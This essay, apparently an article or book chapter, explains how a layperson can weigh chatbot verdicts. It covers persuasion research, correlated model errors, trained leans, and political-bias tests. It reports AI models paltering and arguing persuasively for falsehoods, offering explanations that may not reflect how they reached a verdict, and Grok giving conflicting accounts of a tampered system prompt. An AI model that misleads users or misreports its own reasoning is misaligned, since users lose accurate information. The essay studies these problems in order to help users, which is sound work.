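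Costello and colleagues' results mean that if a chatbot's answer is misleading, whether by mistake or because someone who controls the instructions wanted it to be, the quality of the argument probably won't reveal it. The results don't mean that everyday answers are likely to be misleading, because ordinary users seldom ask a chatbot to argue for a falsehood. They ask whether something is true, and the chatbot chooses which side to argue.

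### Misleading with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds compared with the second experiment, but hardly made the model less persuasive when it argued against the theories. The instruction also made the model less likely to argue for them. According to an earlier version of the paper, it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model often began by arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points.

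Even so, belief in the conspiracies rose by 4.6 points on average, and only about 6% of the supporting claims were false. In the earlier version, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements *paltering*. The speaker picks suggestive facts, leaves out the context, or puts two true claims side by side so that they seem to imply a third.

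Suppose a chatbot told the heartburn patient that a study of several thousand older people had found more memory problems among those who took the tablet, that the leaflet lists confusion as a rare side effect, and that the manufacturer had settled a lawsuit over the drug. All three statements could be true even if the tablet does not affect memory. The people who took it may have been sicker to begin with, the confusion may be temporary, and the lawsuit may have been about something other than memory. A patient who looked up each statement would find it confirmed and might end up more worried.

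Direct justification therefore requires a layperson to check the premises and judge whether they support the conclusion. Paltering, which misleads people with true statements, exploits a listener's inability to make that judgment. It is also a problem for fact-checkers, because they can't mark any one sentence as false.

### Why longer answers persuade

People can't tell good arguments from bad partly because they respond strongly to the number of claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They tested eight instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared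 with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the set-ups that the researchers identified as the most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all set-ups, the AI averaged under 6 claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

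The false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of good facts when it has to produce many of them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would most change the listener's mind, and they sent the listener that reply. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 points. This method is close to what Brewer feared, because it selects arguments by their predicted effect on the listener.

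Human experts can't match the volume of argument an AI produces. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

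The researchers then limited the AI's replies to human length and speed. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent two further sessions training against it. Listeners also rated its arguments nearly 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. Slowing a model down and shortening its replies does not change its knowledge, but anyone who judged the AI's expertise by the strength of its arguments would have thought the slower version less expert.

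The number of relevant facts a human speaker gives is a reasonable clue to their knowledge, because it takes years to learn them. A chatbot can easily produce 37 claims, true or not, and listeners were bad at telling which were true. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

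The questions were about policy, where changing your mind need not be a mistake, so the results are better evidence of what persuades people than of what deceives them. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conspiracy believers in the 2024 study had shown no such decline after two months. The two studies differ in too many ways, including how long the researchers waited, to support the conclusion that true beliefs last longer.

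### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Patients usually assume that a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis describes how the doctor reached it. The same assumption about a chatbot may be wrong. It could have called a post false because most of what it read about similar posts called them false, and then written a paragraph about confounding because such paragraphs usually follow that verdict.

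Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of this in *Decoding AI Judgment*. They gave three language models the home pages of 2,302 news sites, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings. The models also had to list the words on the page that determined their answer. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable, and their reasons sounded sensible. They mentioned sensationalism, bias and conspiracy theories for unreliable sites, and neutral language and factual reporting for reliable ones.

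Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web address. Gemini's accuracy, measured by F1, fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. If a model can reach nearly the same ratings without seeing the page, the words it picks out from the page probably explain only a small part of those ratings. The rest must come from what the model already associated with the site's name.

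Rating a newspaper by its reputation is sensible, and often more accurate than rating it by its front page. In an article for Scientific American, researchers who ran a similar test say that human readers also bring expectations about a source, such as whether it has a history of careful reporting. But if the model gives "neutral language" as its reason, the user will think it examined the writing.

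A later version of the study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), also compared the models with human evaluators. Its summary, reprinted in the blog post *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025), suggests that six models often matched the experts but may have relied on word associations instead of reasoning about the context. The researchers call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models form no beliefs and only complete patterns.

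The experiment with web addresses supports a narrower conclusion, because it used small or old models that answered immediately and asked about the reputation of news sites, where memory is unusually helpful. A model that searches the web and reasons through what it finds may well base its verdict on the pages it cites. But the user can't tell from the answer whether it did, because an explanation written to justify a verdict already reached reads the same.

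An argument that a patient can follow and check is just as good if the chatbot composed it after reaching its verdict. But a patient who can't check the argument may rely on indirect justification, taking a careful explanation as a sign of a careful verdict. That inference fails if the explanation had no part in producing the verdict.

The patient can partly test whether the chatbot's verdict depends on the reason it gives. Suppose the chatbot said that the post was false because the studies had not adjusted for earlier illness. The patient could open a new conversation, say that the studies did adjust for it, and ask again. If the chatbot gives the same verdict for a different reason, the verdict probably did not depend on the first reason. If the verdict changes, the reason may have mattered, or the chatbot may only be agreeing with the patient.

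### Opening the source

Checking the sources a chatbot cites is the most defensible way to judge it by its arguments, though it takes some work. A user can look up a cited source to see whether it exists, whether it supports the sentence it is cited for, and whether it goes on to say something the chatbot left out. Many answers, including most of Grok's replies on X, give the user no source to open.

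In Costello and colleagues' experiments, 4.5% of the standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it had to refute a false theory, and 22.8% were false when it had to promote one. Suppose the patient doesn't know which of these two cases a chatbot resembles, and checks one of its claims at random. If the claim is false, the odds that the chatbot is misleading rise by a factor of about 5. If the claim holds up, the odds that the chatbot is on the right side rise by a factor of only 1.24. Five claims that all hold up would raise those odds by a factor of about 2.9, provided that the errors are independent.

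The patient therefore learns more from finding one false premise than from confirming several true ones. In practice the true ones are even weaker evidence, because laypeople can't pick claims at random to check. They check the easy ones, such as the date of the regulator's review, and an AI is less likely to be wrong about those than about what a study adjusted for.

The same check is nearly useless against paltering. Under the instruction to be truthful, 4.0% of the claims in one case and 5.9% in the other were false, so five claims that hold up would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.1. A better defence is to read more of the source than the sentence the chatbot relied on. If it cites a study for the finding that people on the tablet had more memory problems, the study's summary may report that the difference disappeared after adjusting for age and illness. Academic summaries are often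 hard to read, but a patient who can't follow the statistics can still notice that the researchers reached a different conclusion from the chatbot.

The patient could also ask the chatbot to make the best case for the post and then, in a new conversation, the best case against it, using only accurate statements both times. When GPT-4o was restricted to accurate statements, its case against the conspiracy theories moved people more than twice as far as its case for them. Each person heard only one side, so nobody knows how well the method would work for someone reading both. The exercise would at least show the patient how convincing the chatbot can be about a claim it has just called false, which makes it hard to treat the feeling of being convinced as more than very weak evidence.

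## Asking a second AI

The heartburn patient could ask a chatbot from another company the same question. Suppose it also answers "false". Two doctors who examined the patient separately and reached the same diagnosis would be much more convincing than one doctor. Whether the same is true of two chatbots depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman imagines a novice who hears one expert, X, accept a hypothesis H and then hears another expert, Y, agree. By the odds rule, the novice should multiply the odds on H by the likelihood ratio of X's opinion, and then by this:

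P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false)

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Y's agreement is evidence for H only if the ratio is above 1, meaning Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

The guru's disciples fail this test. They agree with him with probability 1 whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1, even though each disciple is exactly as accurate as the guru. A less devoted follower, Y, who repeats 80% of what X says whether it is true or false, also fails because the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". People who pass on a rumour without checking it are another example.

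At the other extreme, two sources are *conditionally independent* if, once the truth is fixed, knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's. They will still often agree, as two good thermometers in the same room do, because both respond to the same fact. Partial independence is enough for Y's answer to add evidence, and Goldman describes two ways to get it. Y might reach the conclusion without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them.

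Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that a dependent opinion can sometimes add something. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of "going by the numbers", but grants that Goldman's principle has some truth in it, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades. In these, people who choose one after another copy those before them, so the choices of a long line of people may reflect the evidence of only the first few.

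An example in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows how a copied opinion can count as evidence. You are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy Beth. Chad's answer seems to count for nothing. Lackey objects that Chad may have checked Beth's reasoning, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, before copying her. In either case, his agreement is some evidence that she is right.

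Goldman's ratio can accommodate this, because if Chad chooses carefully whom to copy, he is less likely to agree with someone who is wrong. So the objection works against the claim that followers never count, but not against the ratio. Barnett proposes a test that gives similar results. If hearing one opinion lets you predict another with certainty, the second adds no evidence. Suppose one person judges a chick's sex by its head movements and millions of people judge it by its strut, and both methods are right 90% of the time. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", the chick is about equally likely to be either. Likewise, a million people who all got their answer from the same chatbot provide only as much evidence as the chatbot alone.

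### Two AIs at even odds

Suppose the patient starts at even odds and becomes 90% confident after one verdict from the invented AI. A second, equally accurate AI then gives the same verdict. If the two verdicts are conditionally independent given the truth, the odds rise to 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%.

Now suppose that the second AI is also wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. The 60% is only illustrative. The second AI is still right 90% of the time overall, but many of its mistakes are now the same ones. Out of 100 claims:

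| | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Only the first right | 9 | 4 |
| Only the second right | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Chance that a shared verdict is right | 98.8% | 93.5% |

The second AI agrees with the first about 96% of the time when the first is right (86 times out of 90) and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 9 for an independent AI. Agreement therefore raises the patient's confidence from 90% to 93.5%, and the chance of a mistake falls by about a third instead of almost nine-tenths.

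A user can't tell how many errors two AIs share from how often they agree. Grok and Perplexity agree on about 79% of the posts that both rate plainly true or false. That could be because each is right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, or because each is right only 74% of the time and they share 60% of their errors. Someone has to know the right answers to tell which explanation is correct.

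### How often models are wrong together

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way may assume that experts are independent. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field very often share influences, and measurements of AI models support his view.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a figure close to the illustrative 60% for three leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which response was better in 400 pairs, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one model was wrong, a second was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times as often as if their errors had been independent. On these figures, agreement between two of the models raises the chance that they are right from about 92% to between 94% and 95%. If their errors were independent, it would be over 99%. A majority vote of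 the three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the best model alone.

Picking the better response is a different task from checking a fact. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 3 pairs in every 100 and the models were right on those, the real figure would be about 42% instead of 64%, which is still far from what independent errors would produce.

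Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested smaller models on 300 real claims and gave every model the same evidence. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which come from different companies, each got a little over 140 claims wrong. They were both wrong on 124, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict, usually "not enough information". One claim was that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence, but both models answered "not enough information", Qwen because the passage didn't name the men. If two chatbots tell the patient that there isn't enough evidence about the tablet, they may agree only because they share a strict standard of proof.

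*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. (The 60% in the table is a different figure. Two AIs that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim always give the same answer, so for those claims the relevant measure is how often they are wrong together.) Models from the same developer shared more of their wrong answers, but only by about 2 percentage points on these questions and 7 in a second test of 349 models. In a third test, in which models rated job applicants, sharing a developer made no clear difference. In all three tests, more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

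*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to shared errors, but the vote also included some weak models, one of which was right only 57.7% of the time. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If 15 models with that average made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore explain why the vote did so much worse than 98%, while the weak models help explain why it did worse than Gemini alone. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer,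 but a layperson would have had no way of knowing which one.

The most dramatic figure probably overstates how similar AI models' errors are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. But he defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would therefore have a correlation of 1, because they faced the same outcomes. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

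### Why they make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so a popular myth is likely to have reached all of them. Spiro suggests that this overlap, similar fine-tuning methods and similar designs lead models to make the same errors, but he did not test any of these causes. There is some evidence for design, since models built on the same base architecture shared about 8 points more of their wrong answers in the larger collection that Kim and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning on human preferences may not be a cause, because when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a short round of it, the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

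Models' errors can also be correlated because some questions are harder than others. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using weaker models' results on each question, the correlation between the leading models' errors stayed almost the same. When they used the other leading models' results instead, it fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The leading models therefore seem to share weaknesses that weaker models don't always have.

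Web search can make AIs more accurate but less independent, because two AIs may find the same article. Suppose the article is right 90% of the time and each AI independently misreports the article's verdict 5% of the time. A single AI is then right 86% of the time. When two agree, they are right 89.8% of the time. Adding more AIs that read the same article can't raise this above 90%, because their agreement is good evidence of what the article says, but not of whether it is right.

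Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe two specialists who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. A novice then has more reason to believe the conclusion than if only one had accepted it, because each specialist used their own expertise to judge the book. Two AIs could add evidence in the same way if they assessed the article instead of just repeating it. The patient can at least check whether the two chatbots cite the same page, which would mean they might be relying on a single source.

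Developers also train models on text written by other models. This is called *distillation* when a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. An imitator that learned a false answer about the tablet is like one of the guru's followers. A model may also pick up another model's mistakes by accident, from AI-written articles on the web. Users can seldom find out which models learned from which. Sometimes two apps even run on the same model, so asking the second app is little more than asking the first one again.

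### When the two disagree

If two equally accurate AIs disagree, their verdicts cancel out, as the AI's and an equally reliable doctor's did. This holds however many errors the AIs share. In the table, each AI is right while the other is wrong 9 times if their errors are independent, and 4 times if they share 60% of them. So a user who doesn't know how independent two AIs are can still interpret a disagreement, but can't tell how much weight to give an agreement.

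When two AIs share errors, they disagree less often and their disagreements catch fewer mistakes. If their errors are independent, the second AI disagrees with the first on 18 of 100 claims and exposes 9 of the first AI's 10 mistakes. If they share 60% of their errors, the second AI disagrees on 8 claims, exposes 4 of the mistakes, and agrees with the other 6.

If one AI is known to be better, the patient should still lean towards it when the two disagree. Suppose the first AI is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, and the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. The first is then right in 14 of every 18 disagreements, or about 78%.

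A third AI asked to break the tie may share its errors with one of the first two, and the majority would then be like Barnett's millions of people who all use one method. The patient will usually learn more by finding out what the disagreement is about. One chatbot may have found a newer study, or one may mean "nobody has shown this" while the other means "studies have ruled this out". The patient can often settle such a difference by opening the pages the two chatbots cite.

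### A more independent source

The regulator's review is a better second source than another chatbot if the patient can understand it. A patient who reads the review directly avoids any mistakes a chatbot made in summarising it. But if the chatbot relied on the review, the review is not a completely independent check on the chatbot's answer, because an error in it would mislead both the chatbot and the patient.

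A pharmacist can consider the chatbot's reasons and think of objections to them, which is what Goldman asks of a second expert. Like a doctor, the pharmacist can also ask about things the patient never typed in. Specialists aren't fully independent of AI either, because models learned from what people wrote. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87), but this is weak evidence because he compared only five topics. A more practical worry is that the pharmacist may look up the answer with a chatbot. The patient can ask how the pharmacist knows, and should ask the original question before mentioning the chatbot's verdict.

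A second model from a developer with different incentives helps mainly against errors that one company trained into its model, and much less against ordinary mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, and a correlation of 0.40 among those of Google's Gemini models. Leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely downloadable models. On these figures, agreement from a small model that is right only two-thirds of the time is about as strong evidence as agreement from another leading model, with a likelihood ratio of around 1.5 for each.

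Asking a second AI is probably a better check than asking the first one again. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small comparison on 46 questions, GPT-4.1 also gave the same wrong answers as two of three Claude models more often than chance would explain, so using a different company's model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

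The patient should ask the second AI the original question without pasting in the first AI's answer. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research showing that a model's judgement moves towards an earlier score it has seen, even when it is told to ignore that score. Once the second AI has given its own verdict, the patient can show it the first AI's reasons and ask for objections, which the patient should then look up.

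## Looking for interests and trained positions

Asking a second AI doesn't help if both companies have trained their models toward the same answer. Suppose AI companies feared lawsuits from people who stopped taking their medicine, and all trained their chatbots to play down reports of side effects. The heartburn patient could then ask five chatbots and get "false" five times. Such a case shows why the patient should ask who gains from an answer. Goldman thinks an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. If two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to mislead, a novice with no other evidence should put more trust in the other.

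An interest can also distort an honest opinion. Goldman mentions expert witnesses whom the defence hires repeatedly, and whose next job depends on how strongly they testify in the current case. He also cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

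We can't tell from the two percentages whether the companies' reports were inaccurate or the companies mainly paid for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. If the two groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit reports were all correct, the companies' reports were favourable to at least 33 of every 38 drugs that deserved an unfavourable report. A favourable report from a company would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.15, which makes it almost no evidence that the drug is good. But if the companies mainly paid for studies of drugs they expected to do well, their reports could be accurate and still mostly favourable.

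An expert's interests and training matter even if the novice doesn't believe the expert is lying. *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophy chapter on experts whose interests only partly match the novice's, treats deception in such cases as a possibility to take seriously. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice who consults more experts will meet the same bias again and mistake it for confirmation. His example is a research community that competes for funding and habitually overstates how well the evidence supports its findings.

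### How an AI comes to lean

*Steering* means training or instructions that push an AI toward a position whether or not the evidence supports it. An AI can also lean without anyone intending it to. Language models learn from text that people have put online. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a report on tests by the Washington Post, Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan says this text tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, points in particular to Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia, which conservatives often accuse of leaning left.

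Companies pay people to score a model's answers and train it to produce answers that score well, so the model can pick up the raters' opinions. Some companies also write down how they want the model to behave. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that Anthropic rewards in training, such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. That seems harmless on questions of values, but on a factual question where one side is plainly right, it could reward a vague answer. Anthropic also lists factual accuracy as a goal, but doesn't rank the two goals.

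A company can change an AI's instructions more quickly than its training. It can put these instructions in a *system prompt*, which is text that it places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt and reports that system prompts can substantially affect how even-handed a model is.

If a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages it opens. In the experiment with PolitiFact's claims, NewsGuard rated as generally credible nearly 99% of the sources that the search-enabled models cited, but the mix skewed left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. According to Stanford's summary, the cause could be the models, their search systems or the supply of material online. Conservative critics see this as plain bias, and Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized* reports their complaint that chatbots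 push left-leaning outlets and silence opposing views.

By contrast, Grok's searches have turned up conservative sources. During the 2026 midterm campaign, its results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, for 23%. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. A source can be accurate and still leave things out, so two chatbots that search different outlets may reach different verdicts even if both report their sources correctly.

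### How much a lean takes off a verdict

In the example of the company that fears lawsuits, suppose there is a 30% chance that the company has trained the invented AI to call any claim of harm from a medicine "false" whatever the evidence, and a 70% chance that the AI judges such claims as usual.

If the post about the tablet is false, the AI will answer "false" in all of the 30% and nine-tenths of the 70%, or 93% in total. If the post is true, the AI will still answer "false" in all of the 30% and, by mistake, in one-tenth of the 70%, or 37% in total. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9 to about 2.5 (93 divided by 37). A patient who started at even odds should now be about 72% confident in the verdict, down from 90%.

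With *s* for the chance of steering, the general rule for this AI is:

likelihood ratio of "false" = (*s* + 0.9 × (1 − *s*)) ÷ (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*))

| Chance that the AI says "false" whatever the evidence | Likelihood ratio of "false" | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a 10% suspicion nearly halves the ratio. The hypothetical AI rarely calls a true claim false by mistake, so a few forced verdicts are enough to outnumber those mistakes.

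A "true" verdict from the same AI can't be a forced one, so it keeps its full ratio of 9. The ratio can be even higher if the lean makes the AI require stronger evidence for one side instead of fixing its answer. Suppose the AI finds strong evidence for 60% of true claims and 2% of false ones, and moderate evidence for another 30% of true claims and 8% of false ones. If it answers "true" in all these cases, it is right 90% of the time, as before. If the company trains it to answer "true" only when the evidence is strong, its "true" has a ratio of 60 to 2, or 30, which raises a 50% probability to about 97%. Its "false" then has a ratio of 98 to 40, or about 2.5 again.

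So the patient should pay much more attention if a chatbot that tends to defend medicines says this one damages memory. A drug company's report that its own drug has failed deserves attention for the same reason.

Asking the same AI again won't expose a trained position, and whether a second AI helps depends on its own lean. Suppose it also answers "false", and that the two AIs' ordinary mistakes are independent (which is generous, given how many errors leading models share):

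| The second AI | Likelihood ratio of both verdicts | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same lean whenever the first has it | 2.8 | 74% |
| Has its own, separate 30% chance of the same lean | 6.3 | 86% |
| Has a 30% chance of the opposite lean | 23 | 96% |

The top row represents Goldman's case of field-wide bias, where the second opinion adds only two points. The bottom row shows why even someone who dislikes a chatbot from the other camp has reason to consult it on a political claim.

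### Altered instructions and required answers

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours, Grok replied to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and was told about the theory and an anti-apartheid song.

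xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. It added that someone had got around its normal review of such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had given much the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. It promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts, but did not disclose who had made the change.

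People noticed this change because Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had taken effect only when someone asked about South Africa, the responses would have looked ordinary. Users also couldn't find out by asking Grok, because it gave conflicting accounts. Grok denied to CNBC that anyone had programmed it to promote the theory, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes it describing a system prompt that told it to accept the theory as real.

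Two months later, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who owned xAI, publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings recounts this, along with a New York Times analysis in which Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions had moved to the right between May and July. Brookings thinks the shift most likely came from further training. If so, reading the published system prompts wouldn't have revealed it.

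Governments can also steer a chatbot's answers. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Such a chatbot is almost certain to give the required answer on the status of Taiwan, whatever the evidence, so that answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But bias on Taiwan is weak evidence of bias on other subjects. When the Washington Post asked about American politics, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek leaned left almost as much as OpenAI's. A patient asking DeepSeek about heartburn tablets has no special reason to worry about Chinese censorship.

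### Who tests for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and each used its own model as the main grader. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

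1. dismissing the user's viewpoint
2. amplifying the user's political stance
3. stating political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side of a question more fully than the other
5. refusing to engage without a good reason

The older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models did about 30% better. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could show bias. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, which a chatbot would use to check a recent political claim.

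Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A competitor's model scored highest, which is some evidence that the grader didn't simply favour Anthropic's models. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with 92% of Claude's individual judgements. But two models trained on similar text could miss the same bias, and would then agree that answers were balanced when many people would call them slanted.

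Brookings objects that nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can tell how the companies built their tests or whether a developer could game them. This objection applies more to OpenAI's test than to Anthropic's, since Anthropic has published its requests and its instructions to the grader.

In 2026, outsiders ran several tests of their own. The Washington Post used questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and asked for answers of at most 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 issues in the Swedish election. Their *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) set tasks such as essays and short blog posts, and Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political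 middle-ground* (2026) summarises the results. The research studio Convovo, led by a Cornell professor, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races without hedging. OpenAI's models and Grok took part in all three, as well as in Anthropic's test:

| Test | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paired requests | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Washington Post's short answers | 80% left-leaning only | 40% left-leaning only, 33% right-leaning only |
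| Swedish writing tasks | mostly neutral | deviated on migration, crime and gender |
| Convovo's forced choice | 97% for the Democrat | 92% for the Republican |

Differences between the versions can't explain much of this. A model can argue equally well for both sides on request and still favour one when it has to choose. Convovo's instructions forced a choice that ordinary users rarely see. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, asked on real accounts in the last days before the midterms. The 30-word limit in the Post's test also left little room for a second side, although Gemini included one in 93% of its answers. OpenAI says it could not reproduce the Post's results.

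The same opinions can also count as left-wing on a test from one country and moderate on a test from another. Schaul reports that OpenAI's model supports single-payer health care, which puts it on the left in the United States. In Sweden, where taxes pay for most health care, that view would hardly distinguish one party from another.

Another problem is the small number of questions. The Post's percentages are consistent with a list of 30, so Grok's 40% and 33% would differ by only two answers. Results also varied between tests for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab built to be conservative. Arya scored as the most conservative model in Brookings' quizzes, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Someone who knew only Gab's aim could have guessed Arya's lean wrongly.

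### Slanted, uneven, or a matter of values

None of these tests shows whether an AI's verdicts on factual claims are wrong more often for one side. An accurate fact-checker will rate one party's claims false more often than the other's if that party makes more false claims, so this difference doesn't by itself show bias, though people who accuse a fact-checker of bias often cite it.

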